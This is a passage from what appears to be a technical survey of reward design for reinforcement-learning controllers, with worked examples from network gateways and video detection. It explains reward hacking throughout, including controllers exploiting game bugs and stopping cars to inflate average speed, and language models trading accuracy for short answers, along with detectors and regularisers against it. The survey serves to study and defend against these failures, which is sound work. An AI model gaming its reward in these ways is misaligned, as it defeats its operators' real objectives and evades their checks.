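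A search can use new reward weights immediately, but a trained network reflects the weights used in its training unless it takes them as an input, as Terekhov and Gulcehre's does. Even then, if the controller's behaviour changes the weights, it may learn to choose actions partly for their effect on future weights.

*TrimMoE* also adapts the confidence threshold for stopping early, moving it towards the average confidence of recent early stops. The system stops early only when confidence is at or above the threshold, so that average cannot be lower than the threshold. If all users share one threshold, it seems that the threshold can only rise, so the system will gradually stop early less often. This follows from the published formula, but the paper does not report it.

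Li, Bai and colleagues measured up to 62.8% lower latency than a competing system. They removed four components in turn to see what each contributed, but did not compare adaptive weights with fixed ones, so it is unclear whether adapting the weights helped.

### Trial and error

Most designers set the weights by hand, the process that Hayes and colleagues criticise, rather than calculating prices or adapting the weights automatically. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers that train driving systems with reinforcement learning. The design process was described for eight of them, and in all eight cases the researchers had written a linear reward and then revised its weights or terms by hand until the trained policy satisfied them. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a run. The details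 missing from the other nine were obtained by correspondence.

Adjusting the weights until one learning algorithm performs well can overfit the reward to that algorithm, so that the reward works poorly with another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found evidence of such overfitting in a controlled study of experts designing rewards, reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. For a detection controller, the problem could appear when the team switches algorithms or even changes the learning rate. Retraining with a second algorithm before settling on the weights is a reasonable check.

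Booth and colleagues also found that experts tended to judge how good each action was in each state, whereas training maximises the total reward over time. For example, a designer might set the reward during a flood at 1 for dropping the hostile packets, 0.5 for limiting the packet rate and 0 for only monitoring. That ranking is sensible for a single step but, like the anomaly-confidence term, it can reward the controller for keeping the flood going. With a discount factor of 0.9, limiting the rate of an endless flood earns a total of 5, while dropping the packets earns 1 if that ends the flood.

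Trial and error is also slow. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained 517 policies to study three reward terms for simulated arm movements: a bonus for finishing the task, a penalty for distance from the target and a penalty for effort. They note that each change to a reward can take 12 to 72 hours to train with the most detailed models of the body. At 12 hours each, a detection reward with five weights would take 128 days to explore on one workstation, even with only four values for each of its four ratios. (Multiplying all five weights by the same number does not change the best policy, so only the ratios matter.)

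They advise adding terms only when needed. The effort penalty was often unnecessary, and they suggest leaving it out unless the movements become unstable, for example by trembling. A gateway designer could similarly start without the memory and carbon penalties and add them only if the trained controller wastes memory or power.

Language models now automate much of this loop by writing a reward, training a policy with it and revising the reward based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and finds that gains shrink in later rounds. It suggests this happens because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. Automation makes the search easier, but an automated search can still mostly adjust the weights when the problem is a missing or badly chosen term.

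### Tuning for one situation at a time

Weights that work on a quiet road may fail at a busy junction, and adjusting them for the junction may make them worse on the quiet road. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) presents a method that lets designers set weights separately for each situation. The method treats each set of weights as evidence about the true reward. It assumes that designers are more likely to choose weights that produce behaviour scoring well on the true reward, and calculates which true rewards would best explain all the choices together.

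In one study, 30 online workers adjusted sliders for five small grid worlds, trying to reproduce a route they were shown. A second study used a robot arm. Across the two studies, working on one situation at a time took 51% less time on average than working on all of them together. It also led to 70% less regret in new environments, where regret is the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. The advantage came mostly when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and the two approaches performed about equally well when every environment contained all of them. Traffic scenes probably resemble the first case, since one may have heavy queues and another poor light. However, the grid-world participants were not reinforcement learning experts, and they were given a correct answer to aim for, which a designer does not have.

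Someone also has to think of the difficult situations. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) automates this step. The method keeps a range of plausible true rewards and proposes the environment that would best distinguish between them. The current weights tend to fail in that environment. In a simplified driving task, this method improved behaviour in unseen environments faster than the alternatives tested. A similar tool for gateways might suggest the case of the fifty reconnecting cameras.

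### What happens when one weight changes

Weight sweeps show how much the choice of weights matters. In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find events in videos, with rewards for correct format, accuracy and short answers. Although the model is not a detection controller, answer length plays much the same role as latency. They trained it with four sets of fixed weights and kept all other settings the same. Accuracy here is the share of queries for which the predicted and true time spans have an intersection over union of at least 0.5.

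| Weights on format, accuracy and length | Length weight / accuracy weight | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 0 | 42.1% | 1,180 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 42.9% | 931 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 40.6% | 846 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 37.8% | 468 |

Accuracy varied by five percentage points and length by a factor of 2.5. A small length penalty did not reduce accuracy and may have raised it slightly. Someone who tested only the two largest length weights would have concluded that any reduction in length lowers accuracy. The third row is harder to interpret because it also changes the balance between format and accuracy.

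Li, Guo and colleagues also tested a method that calculates new weights for each question during training. The model writes a group of answers, and the method puts their rewards on a common scale, then picks the weights that make the combined reward vary least across the group. This reached 43.4% accuracy with 579 tokens, a better combination than any of the first three rows. A finer sweep might have found fixed weights that came closer, since they never tried 1, 2, 2 or 1, 2, 3.

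The method gives more weight to a reward that conflicts with the others. It would handle the gateway's overlapping energy and carbon penalties well, because two terms that always move together would share a weight. But it does not account for which rewards the operator values. Length received the largest average weight, 0.46, because it tended to conflict with the other rewards. An irrelevant term that varied independently would get as much weight as a useful one.

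Some weights can also lead a controller to do nothing. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Nguyen, 2018) tests six sets of weights on a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The controller loses a point for each time step, forward acceleration and backward acceleration, and a run ends after 100 steps if the car has not escaped. With three of the six sets, the controller learned to do nothing, which Nguyen attributes to a time weight that was too low.

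In all three runs the time weight was exactly zero, so nothing in the reward favoured escaping. The experiment does not show what a small positive weight would do, but the designer can calculate this without training anything. Suppose escaping takes 60 steps and 40 accelerations. The total penalty is then 60 times the time weight plus 40 times the acceleration weight, while the penalty for doing nothing is 100 times the time weight. Doing nothing therefore has the lower penalty whenever the time weight is below the acceleration weight.

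### Comparing a reward with human judgement

Another way to test weights without training is to ask whether the reward ranks examples of behaviour as a person would. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced, turns this into a number. A person looks at pairs of trajectories, which are records of what a controller did over a period of time, and says which of each pair is better. The designer then calculates the return of each trajectory under the proposed reward. The coefficient is

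σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs with the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number with opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In the earlier flood example, an operator would rank holding the packet rate at 200 above alternating between 200 and 1,000, and alternating above leaving it at 1,000, which gives three pairs. The reward for falls in traffic orders two pairs correctly but scores alternating above holding, so σ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The reward for a low rate at each step orders all three correctly, so σ = 1. The potential-based reward gives tied scores for every pair, so the formula divides by zero. A designer should therefore check the pair counts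 as well as the coefficient.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the coefficient helps people choose weights. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One author acted as the domain expert and judged pairs of video clips, 15 of which the participants saw. All 11 could see the return that their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained controllers with each participant's final weights.

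Controllers landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The group with the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower. The difference in landings was statistically significant on a one-sided test, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. The result is still encouraging for such a simple tool, particularly because both groups could see whether their weights ranked each pair correctly. However, tuning remained slow, as participants with the coefficient changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

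The coefficient depends on the examples and the person judging them. If no example shows a controller alternating between responses, a reward that encourages this can still score 1. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* also warns that the score may mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes. For example, someone who watches a video feed may prefer the controller that draws more boxes without noticing that some boxes surround shadows.

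### Tests to run

Before training, a designer should calculate the returns of a few trivial policies: do nothing, always use the option with the smallest latency and energy penalty, and, on a gateway, block everything. If any of these returns comes close to that of a policy the operator would want, the weights should be revised. In the priced gateway example, letting every source through costs $5.00 per source and the best rule costs $0.58, a comfortable gap. If the designer had priced a missed attack at $5 instead of $500, letting everything through would cost $0.05 per source, half the price of a single inspection, and the best controller would never inspect anything.

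The comparison also reveals flaws in established rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* studied simulated robots meant to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but human raters judged all nine to move unnaturally. Two simple scripts, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned about as much.

The designer should then rank a few dozen trajectories by hand and check that the reward ranks them in the same order. Some should be ordinary recordings, but the most useful are likely to be deliberate attempts to score well while doing the job badly. For a video controller, these could include using a low resolution that adds false boxes or dropping every slow frame. The designer should rank the trajectories before looking at their returns, since it is easy to find reasons why the reward was right.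 The same examples can be reused to check the reward whenever someone changes a weight. CARD, an automated method, similarly checks that each new reward ranks earlier successes above earlier failures.

After training, the designer should report each term separately in its own units, along with the weights, normalising ranges, discount factor and length of a time step. The detection results should show missed targets and false alarms separately, and the delay results should include the slowest cases as well as the mean. Other operators can then apply their own weights, as they can for individual options using Gao and colleagues' table of accuracy and delay.

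## When stronger optimisation raises the reward and lowers the true objective

More training, a larger network and finer control over the settings all help a controller earn more reward, but this benefits the operator only as far as the reward tracks the true objective. A weakly trained controller may never find the policies that earn a high reward but do poorly on the true objective, so a flawed reward can work in every early test and then fail once the controller is upgraded.

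### Rewards that rank policies differently

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They call a pair of rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If one reward is the proxy and the other is the true objective, switching from one of these policies to the other raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the true objective.

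Two rewards that differ only in their delay weight can meet this definition. The example uses two of the detector settings that Gao and colleagues measured, and each setting's score is accuracy − ω × delay.

| Setting | Accuracy | Delay | Score at ω = 3 | Score at ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, 360P | 0.746 | 90 ms | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| Faster R-CNN, 480P | 0.599 | 49 ms | 0.452 | 0.403 |

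Suppose the operator's true objective gives each second of delay a weight of 3, but the designer's reward gives it a weight of 4. Training that moves the controller from the first setting to the second raises its reward by 0.017 and lowers the true objective by 0.024.

This can happen without any intent on the controller's part. The definition involves only policies and their returns, and a deep Q-network that picks the action with the highest estimated return will make the switch without any information about what the operator wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) states that reward hacking often reflects an agent "optimizing the objective exactly as specified".

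Skalse and colleagues then found that almost no proxies are safe by this definition if the controller may use any policy, including random ones. Two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless for training.

A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each action times how often the policy takes it in that state, with later visits discounted. If we treat these discounted visit counts as the policy's coordinates in a space, the return is a linear function of position. When the return under the reward and the return under the true objective increase in different directions, some small step from any interior point raises the first and lowers the second. Policies that can choose actions at random fill the space without gaps, so there is always a policy at the point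 where that step ends.

The same thing happens with accuracy and delay. Suppose a small change to a mixture of settings adds 10 milliseconds of delay and 0.035 of accuracy. The score then rises by 0.005 at ω = 3 and falls by 0.005 at ω = 4. For any two different weights, some small change raises the score at one and lowers it at the other.

Restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because these sets still contain small regions without gaps. Restricting it to a finite list of policies does, since Skalse and colleagues proved that, if at least two policies on the list behave differently, every reward has some partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it and never conflicts with it. But adding policies to the list can make rewards conflict that previously agreed. Weights of 3 and 3.5 rank the two settings in the table the same way, but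 they give different rankings if the controller can also use RetinaNet at 360P, which has an accuracy of 0.692 and takes 74 milliseconds. RetinaNet scores below Mask R-CNN at a weight of 3 (0.470 against 0.476) and above it at 3.5 (0.433 against 0.431).

These differences are tiny, but the definition doesn't depend on their size. If the delay weight is wrong and the controller maximises its reward, the true score falls short of the best available by at most the error in the weight times the difference in delay between the controller's choice and the best one. In the first example this limit is 1 × 0.041 = 0.041, and the actual loss is 0.024. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never reach the policies that raise the reward while lowering the true score.

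### When the reward leaves something out

An omitted term can do much more damage than a slightly wrong weight. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, all equally valuable to its owner. A reward that covers two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that covers only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, an omission is safe here if the omitted rooms are worth no more in total than any single room the reward covers.

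*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when the attributes a reward omits compete for resources with those it includes. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a shared limit means they can't all increase indefinitely. The system's proxy rewards only some of them.

They first prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could increase the proxy by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, so optimisation would not yet have settled.

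One of their examples is a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true objective is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. Optimising a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement raises each of those to about 7.1. If the other two cannot fall below zero, a system that started at 3, 3, 6 and 6 would therefore fall from a total of 18 to 14.1. (The starting values and totals are calculated for illustration.) In their own simulation, the true objective rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

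A second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can grow without limit. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns usually produce the first condition, because each further gain in a rewarded attribute adds less value, while the sacrifice needed for it removes more.

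Lowering the alarm threshold on a gateway raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reward includes the detection rate but omits false alarms, while the operator's true objective is the detection rate minus twice the false-positive rate.

| Alarm threshold | Detection rate (reward) | False-positive rate | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
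| Strict | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.796 |
| Medium | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Loose | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Alarm on everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The first step improves both the reward and the true objective, so a designer who stopped training there would think the reward was sound. After that, each gain in reward makes the gateway worse. Blocking also lowers the latency and energy penalties, which may strengthen the incentive to block.

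The theorem about unlimited loss does not strictly apply, because a false-positive rate cannot exceed 100%. But the theorem about omitted attributes describes the outcome well, because the controller blocks everyone. The argument also depends on the omitted attribute competing with the rewarded ones, so leaving memory out of a reward does no harm if none of the controller's actions change memory use.

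Jamshidi and colleagues avoid this omission by penalising false positives or blocking. The omission is easier to miss in video, where the detection term is usually just called "accuracy". For example, Li, Bi and Zhang's ideal objective does not penalise false boxes, even when labels are available.

Even a reward that includes every attribute can still fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to systems that value all the same attributes as people do, and finds conditions under which optimising the proxy is still catastrophic. Adding a term to the reward can also cause problems. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy gives a twentieth of the final reward for reaching an intermediate step. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to a state that takes a long time to leave, so it collects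 more reward by waiting at the intermediate step forever. Rewarding a gateway for anomaly confidence has a similar flaw, because recognising an attack is useful only as a step towards ending it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The system can hold the omitted attributes at their current values, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in the true objective. Or the designer can keep revising the proxy to include whatever matters most at the moment, before the system has changed much. The second remedy assumes that the system never sacrifices an omitted attribute without gaining something in return. Without that assumption, the safest instruction in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. On a gateway, both remedies require someone to measure false alarms at least occasionally, for example by checking a sample of blocked connections.

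### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the main early experiment on this problem in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments, trained controllers on them, and evaluated the controllers with the true reward.

In the traffic environment, the controller sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID environment, it tightens, loosens or maintains social distancing rules in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose environment, it gives insulin every five minutes to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is *Riverraid*, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies.

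Pan and colleagues sort the errors into three kinds. A reward can contain the right terms with the wrong weights. It can use the wrong measure, such as average speed instead of journey time. Or it can have the wrong scope, as when a city monitors congestion only on highways and pushes traffic onto local streets.

| Environment | Kind of error | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden transition? |
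|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weight | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Weight | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measure | Speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed monitored only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Weight | Health penalty too small | No | No |
| COVID | Measure | Political cost ignored | Yes | Yes |
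| *Riverraid* | Weight | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Measure | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Measure | Health risk in place of financial cost | Yes | No |

They varied the strength of optimisation mainly by scaling the controller's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases the true reward fell. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain network size because the controller switched to a different strategy. A designer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have had little warning.

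Wrong weights alone misled the controller in one case out of four, while a wrong measure or scope did so in four out of five. This fits the limit on the loss from a wrong weight, and suggests designers should spend more of their time on what the terms measure. But with only nine cases, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur about one time in six even if the kind of error made no difference. Pan and colleagues also chose the flaws by hand, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often each kind of error causes trouble in practice.

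The table lists no misalignment in *Riverraid* for the wrong weight on smooth movement, but when Pan and colleagues trained a controller on that reward for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. If that result is counted as misalignment, it occurred in two of the four cases with wrong weights.

In the other *Riverraid* case, the penalty for shooting caused no drop because larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. However, some controllers found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could stay alive without shooting. *AI Finds A Way* distinguishes gaps like this in the environment from flaws in the reward, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) creates such gaps on purpose. In one of its grid worlds, a cell gives a false bonus of 5 whenever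 the agent presses it, and the agent gets the highest reward by pressing it repeatedly while pushing a box the wrong way. A gateway might have a similar gap if its packet counter reset to zero on restart, since its reward would then record a large fall in traffic.

Pan and colleagues found the same pattern when they strengthened the optimisation in other ways. In the traffic environment, letting the controller choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward and left the proxy about the same. In the COVID environment, more testing gave the controller better information about infections, and the true reward tended to fall slightly. Giving a detection controller more resolutions to choose from or a better estimate of the queue could also lower its true reward.

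### Why stopping a car raised the average speed

In the clearest case of a wrong measure, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward penalises long commutes, while the proxy rewards high average speed. Controllers with small networks let their cars merge, which slightly slowed the traffic behind them. Controllers with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never let them merge.

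A calculation with invented speeds shows how a car can raise the average speed by not merging. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 18 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 20 metres per second and the average is 19.0, but the passenger in the stopped car never arrives. A video controller that serves 21 cameras could similarly raise the average frame rate by ignoring one of them.

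Pan and colleagues checked whether such failures came from obviously bad proxies. They ran each controller 30 times, both early in training and at its highest proxy reward, and calculated the correlation between proxy and true returns. The correlation was lower after training than before, but it was usually positive, and often high, even where reward hacking occurred. The exception was the merging cars, where speed correlated negatively with the true reward.

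A positive correlation between a proxy and the true objective on existing data is therefore weak evidence that the proxy is safe to maximise, because the behaviour that breaks the correlation may not appear in the data until a controller has trained on the proxy. This also applies to summed confidence scores.

*SANTS* (2026) offers evidence from a system closer to a detection controller. Its scheduler decides how much computation a robot uses before acting, with a reward for the quality of the action and a penalty for each update. Replacing the quality measure with the raw error in the robot's movements cut the success rate from 94.4% to 89.7%, but also cut latency from 524 to 436 milliseconds. Removing the update penalty raised success to 94.9% but increased latency to 2,198 milliseconds, which is clearly bad for most uses. Raw error is plausibly the wrong measure, but an operator who cared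 enough about saving 88 milliseconds could prefer its result.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Because the true reward may be unavailable after deployment, Pan and colleagues tested whether a detector program could spot bad policies without it. They gave each detector a trusted policy that performed acceptably, usually one from a small or medium-sized network. The detector ran an unknown policy and compared the probabilities that the two policies assigned to each action in the same situations. It then took either the average or the range of the differences over the run.

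The table shows how well three versions of the detector separated problematic policies from acceptable ones. Each figure is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of the difference between probability distributions.

| Task | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
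|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, wrong measure | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, wrong measure | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every version did badly on at least one task, and nobody would know in advance which to use. The paper also reports each detector's best F1 score, between 0.583 and 0.923, but some of these are less impressive than they look. On the first task, seven of the ten policies were problematic, so flagging all ten would give an F1 of 0.824, which is exactly the best score of all three detectors. The test also includes only 74 policies and leaves out any that the author who labelled them found ambiguous.

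A more basic difficulty is that these detectors measure how much policies differ, so they can also flag a policy that is much better. They are still worth using to trigger a human review. A team that replaces a video controller could run the new one, compute what the old one would have done in each situation, and inspect the largest disagreements. Recordings of the old controller alone would not be enough, since they may leave out situations that the new one creates. Pan and colleagues warn against adding such a detector to the reward, because training would then favour policies that evade it.

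### Staying near a reference policy

A trusted policy can also guide training from the start. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses such a reference policy, for example ordinary human driving or the controller already in use, to define reward hacking. This definition is less demanding than that of Skalse and colleagues, which rules out nearly every practical proxy. A reward is a *correlated proxy* if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

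This is a natural threshold for an operator, because a new controller that does worse than the old one was not worth training. The definition also explains how average speed could seem a sensible proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that speed correlated positively with the true reward, which is based on commute time, under simulated human driving, whereas Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for their controllers. Human drivers rarely stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the problem is hard to see in human driving.

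Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain in true return. With both gains measured in standard deviations of the respective rewards under the reference policy, it is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, which measures how much the two policies differ in how often they visit each state and take each action there. It is zero if these frequencies are the same for both policies, and grows rapidly if the new policy often does something that the reference policy rarely does. If the choice of resolution were the only difference, raising the share of frames at 1080P from 30% to 50% would give a χ² of 0.19. Raising it from 1% to 50% would give about 24.

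Suppose the proxy gain is 0.5 and χ² is 0.36. With a correlation of 0.8, the true gain is at least (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6)/0.8 = 0.175. With a correlation of 0.5, the bound is about −0.04, so the true return may have fallen. A proxy that correlates less with the true objective therefore justifies a smaller departure from the reference policy.

The resulting remedy is to maximise the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common alternative, used in training language models, penalises differences in action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the alternative can miss the problem, because small changes in action can add up to large changes in the situations a controller reaches.

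When frames queue for processing, a small change in action probabilities can keep the controller in states that the reference policy almost never reached. Suppose a frame arrives every 130 milliseconds, and the controller uses Mask R-CNN at 1080P for 30% of frames and at 480P for the rest. The average processing time is 128 milliseconds, so the computer keeps up. If the 1080P share rises to 36%, the average is 132 milliseconds and the queue grows without limit.

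Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in three of Pan and colleagues' environments and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The results are median true returns over five training runs (higher is better). Traffic and glucose returns are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | COVID | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
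| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, with χ² penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, with χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Maximising the proxy alone gave very poor results in all four environments. With the penalty on states and actions, the controller beat the reference policy in all four. It achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose environments, but only 11% in the COVID environment. The penalty keeps the controller close to existing behaviour, which prevents many failures but also rules out some improvements.

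The glucose proxy here rewards low financial cost, while the true reward is the patient's health. Pan and colleagues used them the other way round, reasoning that a poorer patient may need the cheapest treatment. Both versions led to reward hacking. Which reward is the proxy depends on whose objective it is meant to serve, and a gateway's owner and its users could disagree in the same way.

### How much the method needs to know

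The table uses the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true return. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that a designer without the true reward cannot choose the strength this way. They also found that the trained policies still visited some states that the reference policy never reached. The method estimates χ² with a second network, trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. That network had not been trained for long enough, and training it further reduced these visits.

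Their own method assumes only that the true reward has a certain correlation with the proxy, and trains the controller for the worst reward consistent with that correlation. Across five environments, it achieved better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and its true returns remained competitive. The designer still has to choose the correlation. The worst-case figures also exclude runs that entered states the reference policy never visits, where the possible loss is unlimited.

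One version of the method assumes that the designer knows every term in the true reward but not the weights, and prepares for the worst plausible weights. It did best when this assumption held. Its advantage shrank when the true reward contained terms missing from training, so it offers more protection against wrong weights than against an omitted term such as a false-alarm penalty.

A detection team could use a simple rule as its reference policy, such as running full detection every 15 frames. But a strict version of this rule never runs detection on the fourteenth frame, so χ² becomes infinite for any controller that does, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Adding some random variation to the rule would fix this, though it would slightly reduce performance while the team collects data.

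### Stopping before the true return falls

Another way to limit optimisation is to stop it early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when this is necessary. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. They generated many small environments with random rewards, made proxies by blending the true reward with another, and gradually strengthened the optimisation. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell. The figure depends on how they generated the rewards, but it shows that the problem is common but not inevitable.

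Their explanation uses the same space of visit counts as Skalse and colleagues' theorem. Training starts inside the region of possible policies and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy and the true reward point in broadly similar directions, both rise. Eventually the path reaches the edge of the region and has to turn along it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true return, and the same can happen at each later turn.

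After each turn, the proxy also rises more slowly for the same amount of change in the policy. Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown as a signal to stop optimising. If the designer can set an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, their rule gives the point beyond which some plausible true reward would start to fall.

The gateway's alarm thresholds illustrate the idea, with the false-positive rate as a proxy for the amount of change. Moving from strict to medium adds about 19 units of detection rate per unit of false-positive rate. Moving from medium to loose adds 0.44, and the last step adds 0.01. A designer who knew only that false positives might matter up to twice as much as detections would stop at medium, which is the best choice in the table.

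In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any plausible true reward would fall. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds. The experiments used environments small enough to solve almost exactly, and a neural network's training path may be less regular. A team could save copies of the controller throughout training, test each on a small labelled set, and choose the one with the best detection results instead of the highest reward.

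### Repairing the reward where it fails

Limiting optimisation leaves the flaw in the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to remove it. Their method trains a controller on the proxy, then shows an evaluator pairs of runs, one from that controller and one from a reference policy. A neural network learns a correction to the reward from the evaluator's choices, and the process repeats. The method assumes most of the proxy is sound, so it tries to leave the reward unchanged where the proxy ranks a pair correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, it mainly lowers the reward for the worse run.

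In the traffic, COVID, glucose and tomato environments, the repair method matched or beat every alternative tested, given the same number of comparisons. The alternatives included penalties for leaving the reference policy, which did less well because the reference policies were often poor. The repair method needs the reference policy only as a contrast, and it still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference was a randomly initialised network. For the fifty reconnecting cameras, an operator would only have to say that letting them upload is better than throttling them, without working out a new weight.

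The evaluator in these experiments was a simulation that used the true reward, with some random errors. A person reading gateway logs would make different mistakes and might not recognise the better run. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept training on the repaired rewards, the traffic and COVID controllers performed as well or better, but the glucose controller eventually got worse.

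## When the easier term displaces accuracy during training

A reward can train a program to behave badly even when every term measures something the operator wants. Speed is usually easier to achieve than correctness, because almost any program can finish quickly by skipping the work, while getting the answer right takes skill it may not have learned yet. Training can therefore reinforce quick, wrong behaviour until the program does little else. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) analyses this failure mathematically and reproduces it in language models that earn one reward for correct answers and another for short or fast ones.

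### A quick action and a careful one

In their mathematical model, each attempt can earn a reward for correctness, a reward for speed, both or neither. The learner has three actions, and the table gives the chance of each outcome.

| Action | Correct and fast | Fast only | Correct only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quick | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

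Here η is the chance that an attempt earns both rewards, and ρ is the chance that the careful action is correct when the attempt does not earn both. A low ρ means the task is hard.

A rule f turns the two rewards into one number, with f(1,0) for a result that is correct but slow and f(0,0) for one that is neither correct nor fast. Suppose the rule is symmetric, so that a correct but slow result pays the same as a fast but wrong one. The quick action's average reward then exceeds the careful action's by

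(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

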